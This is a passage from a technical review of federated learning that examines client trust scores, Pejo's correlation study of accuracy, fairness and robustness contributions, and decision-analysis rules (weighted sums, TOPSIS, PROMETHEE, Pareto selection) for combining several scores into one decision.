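One bad round costs this client as much trust as it can regain in about five good ones.

The forgetting factor matters most when a client with a long good record changes its behaviour. After 100 good rounds, a client that turns malicious falls below a trust value of 0.5 in 6 bad rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the server gives old rounds full weight ($\gamma = 1$), this takes 70 bad rounds. But faster forgetting also means that a hospital with a temporary fault loses trust quickly, because its years of good service carry little weight.

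Forgetting cannot help with the first bad round, and it helps afterwards only if the server notices that the round was bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore also limit the damage any one trusted client could do. They choose the aggregation weights that minimise the worst possible loss from a single betrayal, while keeping the weighted average trust above a threshold. In a simulation with 50 clients, one trusted client began adding subtle noise to its updates. Training still converged without any defence, but the protective weights lowered the loss.

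Including a client's history in its score doesn't always improve accuracy. Shrestha and Joshi also tested weights based only on the current round's utility score. Accuracy was 98.4% under moderate skew and 96.5% under severe skew, practically the same as with their full trust score. Their attackers misbehaved in every round, so past rounds added no information to the latest update.

### FedAgain: trust from error and distance

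Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, designed a trust score for hospitals that identify kidney stones from endoscope images. They describe it as a dynamic reputation system, but the server computes it afresh in each round and keeps no memory of earlier ones:

$$T_k = \frac{1}{E_k D_k + \varepsilon}$$

$E_k$ is the current global model's loss on client $k$'s own validation data before local training. $D_k$ is the distance between the global model and the client's model after training, and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ prevents division by zero. In the paper's example, one client has $E_k = 0.25$ and $D_k = 0.8$, and another has $E_k = 0.5$ and $D_k = 0.6$. The products $E_k D_k$ are 0.20 and 0.30, so the first client gets about 1.5 times the weight of the second.

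The researchers simulated bad clients by degrading their training images with noise, blur, poor contrast and similar distortions. These are the average accuracies over seven sets of kidney-stone images, with ten clients and ten rounds:

| Rule | 30% of clients degraded | 40% degraded, more severely |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.6% | 68.1% |
| Median | 74.7% | 75.1% |
| Bulyan (Krum-style selection, then trimming) | 73.6% | 64.6% |
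| FedAgain | 72.7% | 72.9% |

FedAgain was more accurate than FedAvg and very steady, but the median was better in both columns. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues object that the median requires the server to know the number of bad clients. This is true of the trimmed mean, but the coordinate-wise median doesn't use that number. When each hospital specialised in a few stone types, FedAgain beat the median by 75.0% to 74.0%, though FedAvg was slightly ahead of both at 75.3%. The results differed between image sets by much more than these margins.

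The formula has weaknesses that these tests would not reveal. The server cannot check $E_k$, which the client reports itself. A high $E_k$ may only mean that the global model has not yet learned to fit this hospital's patients, which is a reason to want its data. The formula also gives higher scores to clients whose models barely change. If one hospital's training program crashes and returns the global model untouched, its distance is zero, so its trust score is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000. Nine working hospitals with products of 0.20 score about 5 each. The crashed hospital therefore gets about 96% of the weight, and the global model barely changes in that round.

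### Absences and poor sensors

Some schemes treat a client that drops out as if it had misbehaved. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, a client that sends nothing counts as a bad client, and the server replaces the missing update with zeros. Shrestha and Joshi base 10% of a client's trust on how often it took part in the previous ten rounds. A client that took part in four of those rounds therefore gets 0.03 more trust than a client that took part in one, even though the server picked both at random.

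Using absences to plan a round makes more sense than using them to weight updates. A hospital that often loses its connection is a bad choice for a round that depends on it, but missing the last three rounds doesn't make the update it does send less accurate. The server could lower the hospital's chance of selection without changing the weight of its updates.

Poor sensors are harder to classify because they do affect the update. Xie and colleagues count hardware and software failures together with attacks, and Malkani notes that researchers commonly model miscalibrated imaging equipment the same way. This is reasonable when weighting a single update, since a corrupted file can do as much damage as a malicious one. It is less reasonable when deciding on penalties or permanent exclusion, because a hospital can recalibrate a scanner once notified of the problem.

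Poor images may also be useful. Two of the three image collections in the FedAgain study came from ordinary cameras under controlled conditions. The third came from an endoscope in a simulated urinary tract, and its motion blur and uneven light made it the closest to what a surgeon would see. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues always tested the global model on images without the added distortions, so their results cannot show whether training on degraded images would have helped it handle them in use. A hospital with an old endoscope could have a low trust score under FedAgain and still make the model more reliable on noisy images.

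## Do the four scores agree about the same clients?

If accuracy, group fairness, reliability and resilience all ranked clients in much the same order, a server could score accuracy alone and skip the other three. Pejo tested this directly and concluded that the four criteria are largely independent of one another. The results support a narrower claim, that a client's accuracy score is a poor guide to its other scores. (Reliability and resilience both describe the global model in this experiment, meaning how steady its predictions are under random noise and under deliberately altered inputs.)

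### The experiment

Pejo trained on 40,000 Adult census records, 30,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 20,000 IMDB film reviews. Each dataset was divided among either 4 or 20 clients, in either an IID split, where all clients have similar data, or a non-IID split, where a random procedure gives them unequal shares. Pejo ran each of the twelve resulting settings five times.

Every run used FedAvg for ten rounds. The server scored each client on each criterion with both GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out, and added up the scores from the last nine rounds. The film reviews have no fairness scores, so comparing accuracy with each of the other criteria gives 32 correlations per scoring method, 16 with four clients and 16 with twenty.

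### How the global model's own scores moved

Contribution scores divide changes in the global model among the clients. The scores leave out the first round, and on Adult the model hardly changed after that, so the scores there divide up very small differences.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, reliability and resilience collapsed as accuracy rose. On the film reviews, neither had a clear trend.

Some loss of robustness may be normal in training. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, studied ordinary image models trained in one place. Early in training, the first layers of a network responded similarly to clean and corrupted versions of an image, but less so as training went on. Freezing those layers early raised accuracy on a standard set of corrupted photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%. This effect is small compared with the collapse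 in Pejo's scores, which probably also reflects how little the model had learned after one round.

Under either explanation, the clients that improve the model's accuracy most may also lower its robustness most. They would then score high on accuracy and low on robustness, even if no client had misbehaved.

### Comparing two rankings

Pejo compares the scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the clients' positions in each ranking. If there are no ties, it is

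$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $d_i$ is the difference between client $i$'s two positions. Clients A, B and C from the earlier examples had Shapley values of 5, 3 and 2 for accuracy and −4, 1 and 6 for fairness. Their positions are 1, 2, 3 on accuracy and 3, 2, 1 on fairness, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/24 = −1. Accuracy and fairness rank these three clients in exactly opposite orders.

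A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 100, but would lead to very different payments. Pejo therefore also reports the root-mean-square difference between each client's accuracy score and its other scores. The largest difference, 0.20, is for resilience under leave-one-out, with 20 non-IID clients on CIFAR-10. However, this measure gives a point of accuracy the same weight as a point of resilience, and resilience on CIFAR-10 varied over more than half of its possible range.

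### Correlations with accuracy

The table shows how each criterion's ranking correlates with the accuracy ranking.

| Setting | GTG: fairness | Reliability | Resilience | Leave-one-out: fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 4 IID | −0.145 | 0.056 | −0.021 | 0.001 | 0.091 | −0.098 |
| Adult, 4 non-IID | −0.162 | −0.152 | −0.127 | −0.045 | −0.248 | −0.031 |
| Adult, 20 IID | 0.000 | 0.080 | −0.021 | −0.066 | −0.085 | −0.261 |
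| Adult, 20 non-IID | −0.040 | −0.042 | −0.036 | −0.209 | −0.338 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 IID | −0.007 | −0.166 | −0.250 | 0.060 | −0.019 | −0.126 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 non-IID | −0.096 | −0.320 | −0.386 | 0.055 | −0.367 | −0.423 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 IID | 0.004 | −0.043 | −0.074 | −0.134 | −0.251 | −0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 non-IID | 0.009 | −0.043 | −0.031 | −0.036 | −0.374 | −0.554 |
| IMDB, 4 IID | – | 0.110 | 0.087 | – | −0.067 | −0.052 |
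| IMDB, 4 non-IID | – | 0.306 | 0.237 | – | 0.255 | 0.196 |
| IMDB, 20 IID | – | 0.064 | −0.016 | – | 0.010 | 0.026 |
| IMDB, 20 non-IID | – | −0.016 | −0.010 | – | 0.112 | −0.056 |

Pejo bases the main conclusion on the GTG-Shapley half of the results, where the correlations are below 0.1 in absolute value "with a few exceptions". Of the 32 correlations, 11 are exceptions, all with four clients. None of the 16 with twenty clients reaches 0.1. Leave-one-out has 15 exceptions, nine of them with twenty clients.

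On CIFAR-10, all 16 correlations between accuracy and either kind of robustness are negative. These correlations are far from independent, because both methods scored the same runs and the two robustness scores tend to move together, but the tendency still looks real. On the film reviews with four non-IID clients, however, both methods give positive correlations, so a consortium could not assume from these results that higher accuracy always comes with lower robustness.

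### How much could be chance

Four clients can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.8 in absolute value a third of the time. If Pejo averaged one correlation from each of the five repeats, unrelated scores could easily produce averages anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. About 11 of 16 such averages would exceed 0.1 in absolute value by chance, the same number as in the GTG-Shapley results.

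Averaging the correlation across repeats can also hide a relationship. If the correlation were 0.8 in two repeats, −0.8 in two others and zero in the fifth, the average would be zero even though the two rankings were closely related in four of the five.

Pejo gives no confidence intervals and does not explain how the correlations were averaged. Each figure is probably not an average of just five correlations, one from each repeat. Without ties, a correlation between two rankings of four clients is a multiple of 0.2, so an average of five would be a multiple of 0.04. Only one of the 16 four-client figures for GTG-Shapley is a multiple of 0.04. Tied scores could explain this, or Pejo may have calculated a separate correlation for each of the nine rounds in every repeat. In that case, if the rounds were independent, the range expected from chance would shrink to about ±0.17. Five of the 16 figures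 would then fall outside it, all of them for robustness on CIFAR-10 or the film reviews. The four-client results therefore don't show that accuracy and robustness are independent. They are either too noisy to be informative or evidence that the two are related.

Another reason the IID settings are a weak test is that every client's data come from the same distribution, so no client is really better than another on any criterion and their order depends mostly on luck. Low correlations in those settings are therefore little evidence about a federation whose clients differ.

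### Why the two methods disagree with twenty clients

Twenty clients should make a better test, because a correlation would rarely fall outside ±0.2 by chance, even if it is an average of only five rankings. Seven of the 16 leave-one-out correlations are outside that range, and all seven are negative. The GTG-Shapley correlations are all close to zero. For resilience with 20 non-IID clients on CIFAR-10, the correlation is −0.554 with leave-one-out and −0.031 with GTG-Shapley.

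Leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley measure different things, since leave-one-out considers only the full group. The shortcuts in GTG-Shapley may also have made its rankings less precise. Pejo set it to skip a round if the model improved by less than 0.001, and to ignore a client's marginal contribution if it was below 0.002. If accuracy rises by 2 points in a round with twenty clients, the average contribution is 0.1 points, or 0.001, which is half the second threshold. The paper also reports sampling 5% of the possible joining orders. Taken literally, that is about one of the 24 orders for four clients and far too many to compute for twenty, so it is unclear how thoroughly the method sampled.

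Noise of this kind pulls correlations toward zero. A common approximation is

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ measure how well each score agrees with itself when someone repeats the measurement. If two criteria truly had a correlation of 0.8, but each score's agreement with its own repeat was only 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.24. To interpret the near-zero figures, one would need to know how closely the accuracy ranking in one repeat matched the accuracy ranking in the next. Leave-one-out does not sample orders at all, so its results with twenty clients are probably the better evidence, and they count against independence.

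### The other three criteria are related to one another

In Pejo's comparison of fairness, reliability and resilience, the reliability and resilience rankings consistently have a correlation above 0.5 with four non-IID clients. On the Adult dataset, fairness also correlates strongly with both. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which describes all the dimensions as largely independent of each other.

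Pejo suggests that the Adult result may reflect a link between even representation in the data and resistance to disturbance. But it could also arise because a model that predicts a low income for everyone gets a perfect score on all three criteria. An update that moves the model slightly in that direction could raise all three scores at once without representing anyone better.

These correlations support Pejo's case in one respect. They all come from the same four clients and the same runs, so the scores cannot be so noisy that every relationship disappears. Noise alone would not explain why reliability correlates with resilience but not with accuracy. A federation still couldn't safely drop either robustness score, because a correlation of 0.5 means that one ranking accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

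### Grey photographs as a demographic group

The near-zero fairness correlations on CIFAR-10 are weak evidence because the groups are artificial. Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) introduced grey images as a group in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, but they deliberately skewed their dataset. In five of the ten classes, 95% of the training images were in colour, and in the other five, 95% were grey. A model trained on this data learned to associate colour with the first five classes. It classified 89.0% of colour test images correctly, while a model trained only on grey images reached 93.0%.

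Pejo's version makes 5% of every class grey, which removes the skew, so the model has no reason to associate greyness with any class. *Epistemic Uncertainty-Weighted Loss for Visual Bias Mitigation* (2022) treats the two designs as separate benchmarks and describes the version with 5% in every class as a test of bias against a minority. Such a test should check whether the model recognises grey images less well, which the parity gap can fail to detect. If the model makes more mistakes on grey images but spreads them evenly over the classes, it still predicts each class equally often for both groups, so the gap is zero.

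Even the skewed version only loosely represents real groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with gender "wears thin", partly because a model can easily tell grey from colour. They also say their benchmark has no trade-off between fairness and accuracy, the relationship Pejo's correlations are supposed to measure. The only dataset left is Adult, where the four fairness correlations run from −0.162 to 0 under GTG-Shapley and from −0.209 to 0.001 under leave-one-out.

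### One measure for each criterion

A low correlation between two scores doesn't prove that they measure different properties. Tamine and colleagues ranked data points by Shapley value, once using accuracy and once using F1. Both metrics measure performance, but the correlation between the two rankings was below 0.7 on six of the eight datasets, including two where it was negative. By the reasoning applied to Pejo's table, accuracy and F1 would count as separate dimensions of trustworthiness on those two datasets.

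Scoring the same clients by both accuracy and loss would be a useful control. If those two rankings were also nearly uncorrelated with twenty clients, the near-zero correlations for resilience would mean very little. Pejo lists this comparison as future work, and expects individual clients' scores to also depend on the fairness definition, type of noise and attack used.

Changes in rank don't always affect decisions. Diehl and Wilson found that the choice of value function could move the median data point far up or down the ranking. But under a rule that discards the lowest tenth, the choice changed whether a point was kept for only 2% to 5% of all data points. That is still a large share relative to the 10% that the rule discards.

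Two scores can depend on each other even when their correlation is zero. Suppose five clients contribute 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points of accuracy, and 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4 points of resilience. Spearman's correlation is exactly zero, but each client's resilience score can be calculated by subtracting 3 from its accuracy score and squaring the result. A pattern like this could arise if the weakest and strongest clients changed the model's robustness and average ones did not, but it could not be seen in Pejo's tables.

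The experiment also used only one training setup. Clients optimised for accuracy alone, and Pejo notes that robust training, fairness constraints or privacy noise would directly affect the scores. The server always merged updates with FedAvg, and *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) found that Shapley-based scores are unstable when the aggregation rule changes.

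### Variation between rounds

Pejo also measured how much clients' scores varied from round to round. On Adult the variation was tiny, and the paper suggests that scoring a single round might be enough. But the Adult model barely changed after the first round, so the scores were bound to stay close to zero, and the clients' order could still have changed every round.

On the other datasets, the variation was much larger when clients had non-IID data. The table gives standard deviations for the non-IID settings in percentage points, converted from the paper's variances.

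| Dataset | Accuracy, 4 clients | Accuracy, 20 clients | Resilience, 4 clients | Resilience, 20 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.7 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 19.2 |
| IMDB | 1.0 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 14.5 |

Pejo writes that larger federations have more stable scores. This is true of accuracy, but resilience scores became less stable on all three datasets. This is unexpected because each of twenty clients has less influence on the merged model than each of four. A resilience score from one round of CIFAR-10 training has a standard deviation of 19 points, which makes it almost useless for ranking clients, and even a total over nine rounds is doubtful.

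### Accuracy as a stand-in for the rest

Pejo's practical point doesn't depend on the criteria being independent. The largest positive correlation with accuracy, out of 64, is 0.306. If a server on CIFAR-10 used accuracy scores to pick the clients that help most with robustness, it would tend to do slightly worse than picking at random. Noise may hide some agreement, but a real server has to work with noisy scores too.

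Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment in *Reward Systems for Trustworthy Medical Federated Learning* (Pandl, Leiser and colleagues, 2022), which used real patient groups and 40 repetitions. It scored institutions on both performance and bias, although Pejo later wrote that contribution scores in the literature had always measured performance, "without a single exception". The experiment simulated a federation of six institutions, two from each of three large chest X-ray collections, all with the same number of scans. It measured performance by ROC-AUC, and bias by the difference in ROC-AUC between younger and older patients or between women and men.

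The researchers converted Shapley values into payments from a pot of 60 units for each criterion. An institution earned more from the bias pot the less it added to the model's existing bias, and most of all if it counteracted that bias. In one version of the experiment, one institution in each pair had only younger patients and the other only older ones:

| Institution | Payment for performance | Payment for low age bias |
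|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, younger patients | 7.58 | 4.05 |
| MIMIC-CXR, older patients | 7.03 | 9.68 |
| CheXpert, younger patients | 6.92 | 2.21 |
| CheXpert, older patients | 6.66 | 9.62 |
| NIH, older patients | 4.60 | 22.08 |
| NIH, younger patients | 4.58 | 9.21 |

(The paper's section on payments appears to swap the names NIH and CheXpert. The names above follow its table of Shapley values.)

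The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.31, whether the institutions are divided by age or sex. Six institutions are too few to conclude much from that correlation, but the individual differences are more convincing. In each pair, the institution with older patients earned significantly more for low bias, because the model was more accurate on younger patients and the older patients' scans added less to that bias. The NIH institution with older patients earned more than twice as much for low bias as any other member, but a federation that paid only for performance would have ranked it fifth out of six.

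## How can several scores be combined into one decision?

A federation that wants to pay, weight or exclude a member, such as the NIH institution with older patients, needs a rule for combining that member's results on performance and bias. Adding Pandl and colleagues' two payments would put this institution first, with 26.68 units to the next institution's 16.71. Another rule could rank it much lower. Pejo leaves combining scores to future work, but decision analysts have studied the same problem for decades with suppliers, students and building sites instead of clients.

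Clients A, B and C from the earlier sections are enough to show how the rules differ. The table gives their Shapley values, first in points and then rescaled so that the lowest client on each criterion gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

| Client | Performance | Fairness | Performance, rescaled | Fairness, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

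Eight common rules give these results, with equal weights wherever a rule uses weights:

| Rule | First place | Can strength on one criterion offset weakness on another? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rescaled scores | A and C tie | Yes, without limit |
| Product of rescaled scores | B | Partly, but nothing offsets a zero |
| Worst rescaled score | B | No |
| Minimum fairness of 0, then performance | B | Not below the minimum |
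| Priority order, performance first | A | No |
| Distance to an ideal (TOPSIS) | A and C tie | Yes |
| Pairwise comparison (PROMETHEE) | C | Yes, up to a cap |
| Keeping all Pareto-optimal clients | All three stay | One best score is enough to stay |

### Adding the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of one half on each raw score, A gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−4) = 0.5, B gets 2 and C gets 4. C wins mainly because the fairness scores span 10 points, while the performance scores span only 3. After rescaling, the totals are 0.5, 0.42 and 0.5, so A and C tie. Equal weights on the raw scores give the same ranking as weights of 3/13 (23%) on performance and 10/13 (77%) on fairness on the rescaled scores.

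Rescaling isn't always an improvement. If the federation cares as much about one point of parity gap as about one point of accuracy, the raw sum is the right score. Rescaling makes the difference between the best and worst clients count equally on every criterion, even when that difference is only a hundredth of a point of noise.

Adding quantities on different scales can also cancel a criterion by accident. Kahenga, Bagula and colleagues (2025), in *FedFiTS*, select clients by the score

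$$\text{score}_k = \alpha q_k + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_k$$

where $q_k$ is the client's share of all the data and $\theta_k$ is an angle that grows as accuracy on the client's data rises and loss falls. The angle can reach 1.57 radians, but in a federation of 100 equal clients every share is 0.01. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the data share adds 0.005 to the score and the angle adds up to 0.79. The same $\alpha$ would give data size much more influence in a federation of three hospitals.

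In any weighted sum, a high enough score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another, however low. With equal raw weights, a client with 20 points of performance and −18 of fairness would finish ahead of client A. In *PEJWAK*, a paper on aggregation rules in general, Edalatpanah (2026) raises this as the main objection to adding scores.

### Why no weighting puts B first

B is not the worst client on either criterion, and no client beats it on both. Even so, no choice of weights in a sum can put it first. If $w$ is the weight on rescaled performance, the totals are

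$$A = w, \qquad B = \frac{w}{3} + \frac{1-w}{2}, \qquad C = 1 - w$$

B beats A only if $w$ is below 3/7 (about 0.43) and beats C only if $w$ is above 0.6, so no weight lets B beat both.

The reason is visible on a graph with performance on one axis and fairness on the other. The straight line from A to C passes through a fairness of 2.67 at B's performance of 3. B's fairness is 1, so B lies below the line. The client with the highest weighted sum is the one farthest out in the direction set by the weights, and in every direction that favours higher scores, A or C lies farther out than B. Rescaling the scores only stretches the axes, so B stays below the line.

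This matters more when the federation must choose one partner or award one prize than when the server is dividing influence among several clients. With a single winner, B will never come first, whatever weights are tried. When influence is divided, one third of A's scores plus two thirds of C's gives a performance of 3 and a fairness of 2.67, which is better than B.

### Multiplying the scores or taking the worst

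Multiplying the rescaled scores gives 0 for A, 0.17 for B and 0 for C. A single zero makes the product zero, however large the other scores are. A federation can weight the scores by raising each one to a power before multiplying.

That property is useful when a zero is meaningful, as in ProDiGy, where colluders who send identical updates score zero. It is a drawback after rescaling, because the lowest client on each criterion always gets a zero, even if it trails by a tenth of a point. Multiplying raw contribution scores is worse, because two negative scores give a positive product. A client with −2 on performance and −3 on fairness would score 6, twice as much as B.

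Under the worst-score rule, each client gets the lower of its two rescaled scores, which is 0 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. A related rule, the weighted Chebyshev method, measures how far each client falls short of the best score on each criterion, then ranks clients by their largest weighted shortfall, smallest first. B's shortfalls are 0.67 and 0.5, while A and C each have a shortfall of 1. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can rank any client in B's position first if the server chooses suitable weights. *DisC* (2026), a scheme for wireless federations, uses a modified Chebyshev method to weight clients, treating each client's loss as a separate objective. It aims for similar accuracy across clients and does not measure demographic groups.

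Edalatpanah proposes a compromise between adding and multiplying that moves each score toward the client's own average before adding the scores. With two equally weighted criteria, the adjusted score is the square root of the product of the original score and the average. A's average is 0.5, so its performance score of 1 becomes 0.71, and its fairness score stays at 0. Averaging the adjusted scores gives 0.35 for A, 0.41 for B and 0.35 for C. B ranks first, but A and C keep most of their credit. Edalatpanah demonstrated the method on a choice of suppliers, so its behavior with noisy contribution scores is unknown.

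### Minimum scores and priority orders

A server can set a minimum score on one criterion and exclude any client below it, whatever the client's other scores. If the minimum fairness score is 0, the server excludes A, and B then beats C on performance. If the minimum is −5, A stays and wins. Noise alone could move a client from −0.1 to 0.1 and so reverse a decision near the cut-off. A server can soften the cut-off by steeply reducing the scores of clients below it, as *GuardFed* does for severe lapses in fairness.

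*Multi-Criteria Client Selection and Scheduling with Fairness Guarantee for Federated Learning Service* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) combines minimums with a weighted sum. Each client gets eleven scores between 0 and 1. Seven describe computing resources, power and connection, two describe the size and balance of the dataset, and two describe the quality of the client's past models and how often it returned its update. The server excludes clients that fall below a minimum on any of the first nine scores, then chooses those with the highest total weighted score that fit within a budget. The last two scores have no minimum, so a client with fast hardware can make up for a history of dropping out.

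Under a priority order, the server compares clients on the most important criterion and uses the next only to break ties. The ranking is A, B, C with performance first and C, B, A with fairness first. Scores with several decimal places almost never tie, so the second criterion would rarely have any effect.

Treating close scores as ties can produce a cycle with no winner. Suppose the server compares participants on performance first, counts any difference of up to 2 points as a tie, and breaks ties on fairness. Participants A and B tie on performance, and B wins on fairness. B and C also tie on performance, and C wins on fairness. But A beats C on performance by 3 points, so each participant loses to one of the others. The server can avoid this by sorting performance scores into fixed bands, but two close scores will then be treated as different if they fall on opposite sides of a cut-off.

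Xu and Leung (2026), in *Fed-Equilibrium Framework for Topological Pareto Control*, apply a priority order to whole groups of updates. The server first rejects updates that point away from the consensus, then decides how much weight to give a minority of sites. They simulated 10 Canadian sites with 37,287 records and 3 US sites with 974. After trying minority weights from 0.1 to 14, they chose 2.0, where the trade-off curve between the two groups bends most sharply. The loss at the US sites was 0.340, compared with 0.857 under FedAvg, while the loss at the Canadian sites was about the same under both methods.

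This is good evidence for raising the weight of small sites, but it doesn't test the priority order. All the updates were benign and pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so the filter had nothing to reject. A stricter test would include a small honest site whose updates look suspicious, because the filter could then remove the site that the second step is meant to help.

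### Distance to an ideal client

The Technique for Order of Preference by Similarity to Ideal Solution (TOPSIS), which Hwang and Yoon introduced in 1981, ranks options by their distance from two imaginary ones. Costa, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *TOPSIS-RAD*, set out the steps. The server rescales and weights the scores, then forms an ideal client from the best score on each criterion and an anti-ideal client from the worst. If $d^+$ is a client's distance from the ideal and $d^-$ is its distance from the anti-ideal, its score is

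$$\text{closeness} = \frac{d^-}{d^+ + d^-}$$

With scores rescaled to 0–1, the ideal client is at (1, 1) and the anti-ideal is at (0, 0). B is 0.83 from the ideal and 0.60 from the anti-ideal, so its closeness is 0.60 / 1.43 = 0.42. A and C are each at a distance of 1 from both points, so their closeness is 0.5. B ranks last because closeness in TOPSIS increases with distance from the anti-ideal as well as nearness to the ideal, and the extreme clients, A and C, are farther from the anti-ideal. No weights would put B first, since B is always nearer to the anti-ideal than to the ideal.

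The original version of TOPSIS instead rescales each score by dividing it by the square root of the sum of all squared scores on that criterion. With equal weights, closeness is then 0.26 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.74 for C. This rescaling leaves the fairness scores more spread out than the performance scores, so C ranks first instead of tying with A.

### Comparing clients in pairs

The Preference Ranking Organization Method for Enrichment of Evaluations (PROMETHEE) dates from the early 1980s. It compares every pair of clients on every criterion. If client $a$ leads client $b$ by $d$ points on criterion $j$, the strength of preference for $a$ is

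$$P_j(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le q_j \\ \dfrac{d - q_j}{p_j - q_j} & q_j < d < p_j \\ 1 & d \ge p_j \end{cases}$$

A lead of up to $q_j$ on criterion $j$ gives a client no preference over another, and a lead of $p_j$ or more gives it full preference. The server uses its weights to sum these preferences across all criteria. A client's net flow is its average preference over the other clients minus their average preference over it.

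Suppose a lead has to exceed 1 point to count on either criterion, and counts in full at 3 points for performance and 5 for fairness. With equal weights, the preferences are:

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Net flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.25 |

C leads A by 10 points on fairness and B by 5, but both leads count the same. This cap limits how much one outstanding score can make up for weak ones. The lower threshold is especially useful for contribution scores, because the server can set it near the size of the random variation between repeated runs. Some related outranking methods also include a veto, which blocks a preference for any client that is too far behind on one criterion.

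### Keeping every client that no other dominates

One client dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. A client is Pareto-optimal if no other client dominates it. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal, so a server that keeps every such client keeps all three.

This rule needs neither weights nor rescaling, but it often narrows the choice very little. If twenty clients had unrelated scores, on average 3.6 would be Pareto-optimal with two criteria and about 11 with four. A client with the best accuracy always stays, however unfair it makes the model.

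The server then needs another way to choose among the remaining clients. Bhuyan and Moharir (2022), in *Multi-Model Federated Learning*, choose each round's participants at random from the Pareto-optimal clients. In their setting, clients help to train several unrelated models, and each client has one score per model, which rises with its recent loss on that model and with the time since the server last selected it. On synthetic non-IID data, this method worked better than purely random selection with two clients per round but worse with 64. On photographs of celebrities, where the two models detected smiles and glasses, the methods performed about equally well with ten clients per round.

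### How a new client can reverse the order of the others

Suppose the server rescales the scores to 0–1 and gives performance a weight of 0.45. Client C leads with a combined score of 0.55. Client D then joins with a performance score of 2 and a fairness score of −14, and the other clients' raw scores stay the same.

| Client | Total before D joins | Total after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.725 |
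| B | 0.425 | 0.563 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| D | – | 0 |

A now leads and C has dropped to third, although D is no better than any of them on either criterion. D's low score doubled the range of the fairness scale from 10 points to 20, which halved the value of each fairness point. Before D joined, one point of performance was worth 2.7 points of fairness. Afterwards it was worth 5.5. (In a real federation, D would also add new coalitions and so change the others' Shapley values, but here the whole change comes from rescaling.)

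Decision analysts call this a rank reversal. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), systematic study of it began when Belton and Gear showed that adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the others in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, another widely used method. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) reports that some form of rank reversal occurs in almost every multi-criteria method. In the PROMETHEE example, adding D breaks the tie between A and B. A rises to 0.25 and B only to 0.08, because A clearly beats D on both criteria, while B clearly beats D only on fairness.

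Fixed bounds prevent the reversal in a weighted sum. If the server rescales both criteria from a range of −20 to 20, the totals are 0.501 for A, 0.548 for B and 0.605 for C, whether or not D takes part. But the server must choose the bounds in advance, and they affect the result as much as the weights do. Costa and colleagues point out that the possible range is often unknown, and that if a newcomer falls outside it, the server must either reject the newcomer or change the scale for everyone. Bounds can also be too wide. If marks on a scale of 0 to 100 all fall between 15 and 40, a 35 is excellent but looks mediocre.

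Costa and colleagues' variant of TOPSIS removes unacceptable options before rescaling and treats any score above a desired level as equal to that level. With a minimum fairness score of −10, the server would remove D first, and C would lead again. The cap keeps unusually good clients from stretching the scale, which they can do as much as unusually bad ones. They demonstrate these effects only on three toy examples.

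### Scoring a combination of properties directly

So far, the server has scored each property separately and then combined the scores. It could instead combine the properties of the model into a single value function and compute one Shapley value for each client. For a weighted sum, both routes give the same answer. The Shapley value of client $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_\pi)\big]$$

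where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ in which the clients could join, and $P_\pi$ is the group that joined before $i$. If $v = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2$, each term in brackets is $w_1$ times the client's effect on the first property plus $w_2$ times its effect on the second. Averaging over the orders keeps the two parts separate, so

$$\phi_i(w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2) = w_1\,\phi_i(v_1) + w_2\,\phi_i(v_2)$$

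This is the additivity axiom, extended to weights. In the three-client example, averaging the gains in accuracy and fairness for each coalition gives 0.5 for A, 2 for B, 6 for C, 4.5 for A and B, 4.5 for A and C, 6 for B and C, and 6.5 for all three. A adds 0.5 on its own, 0.5 on average when it joins one other client, and 0.5 when it joins both, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same calculation gives 2 for B and 4 for C, as before.

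A federation can therefore compute the separate scores once and change the weights later without testing any more models. The same is true of leave-one-out scores. Two common shortcuts weaken this advantage. GTG-Shapley applies its thresholds for skipping rounds and small contributions to each property separately, so it may skip a round for accuracy but not for fairness. Rescaling by the clients' own highest and lowest scores also changes the effective weights whenever those scores change, so the clients are competing on a differently weighted combination of properties after D joins.

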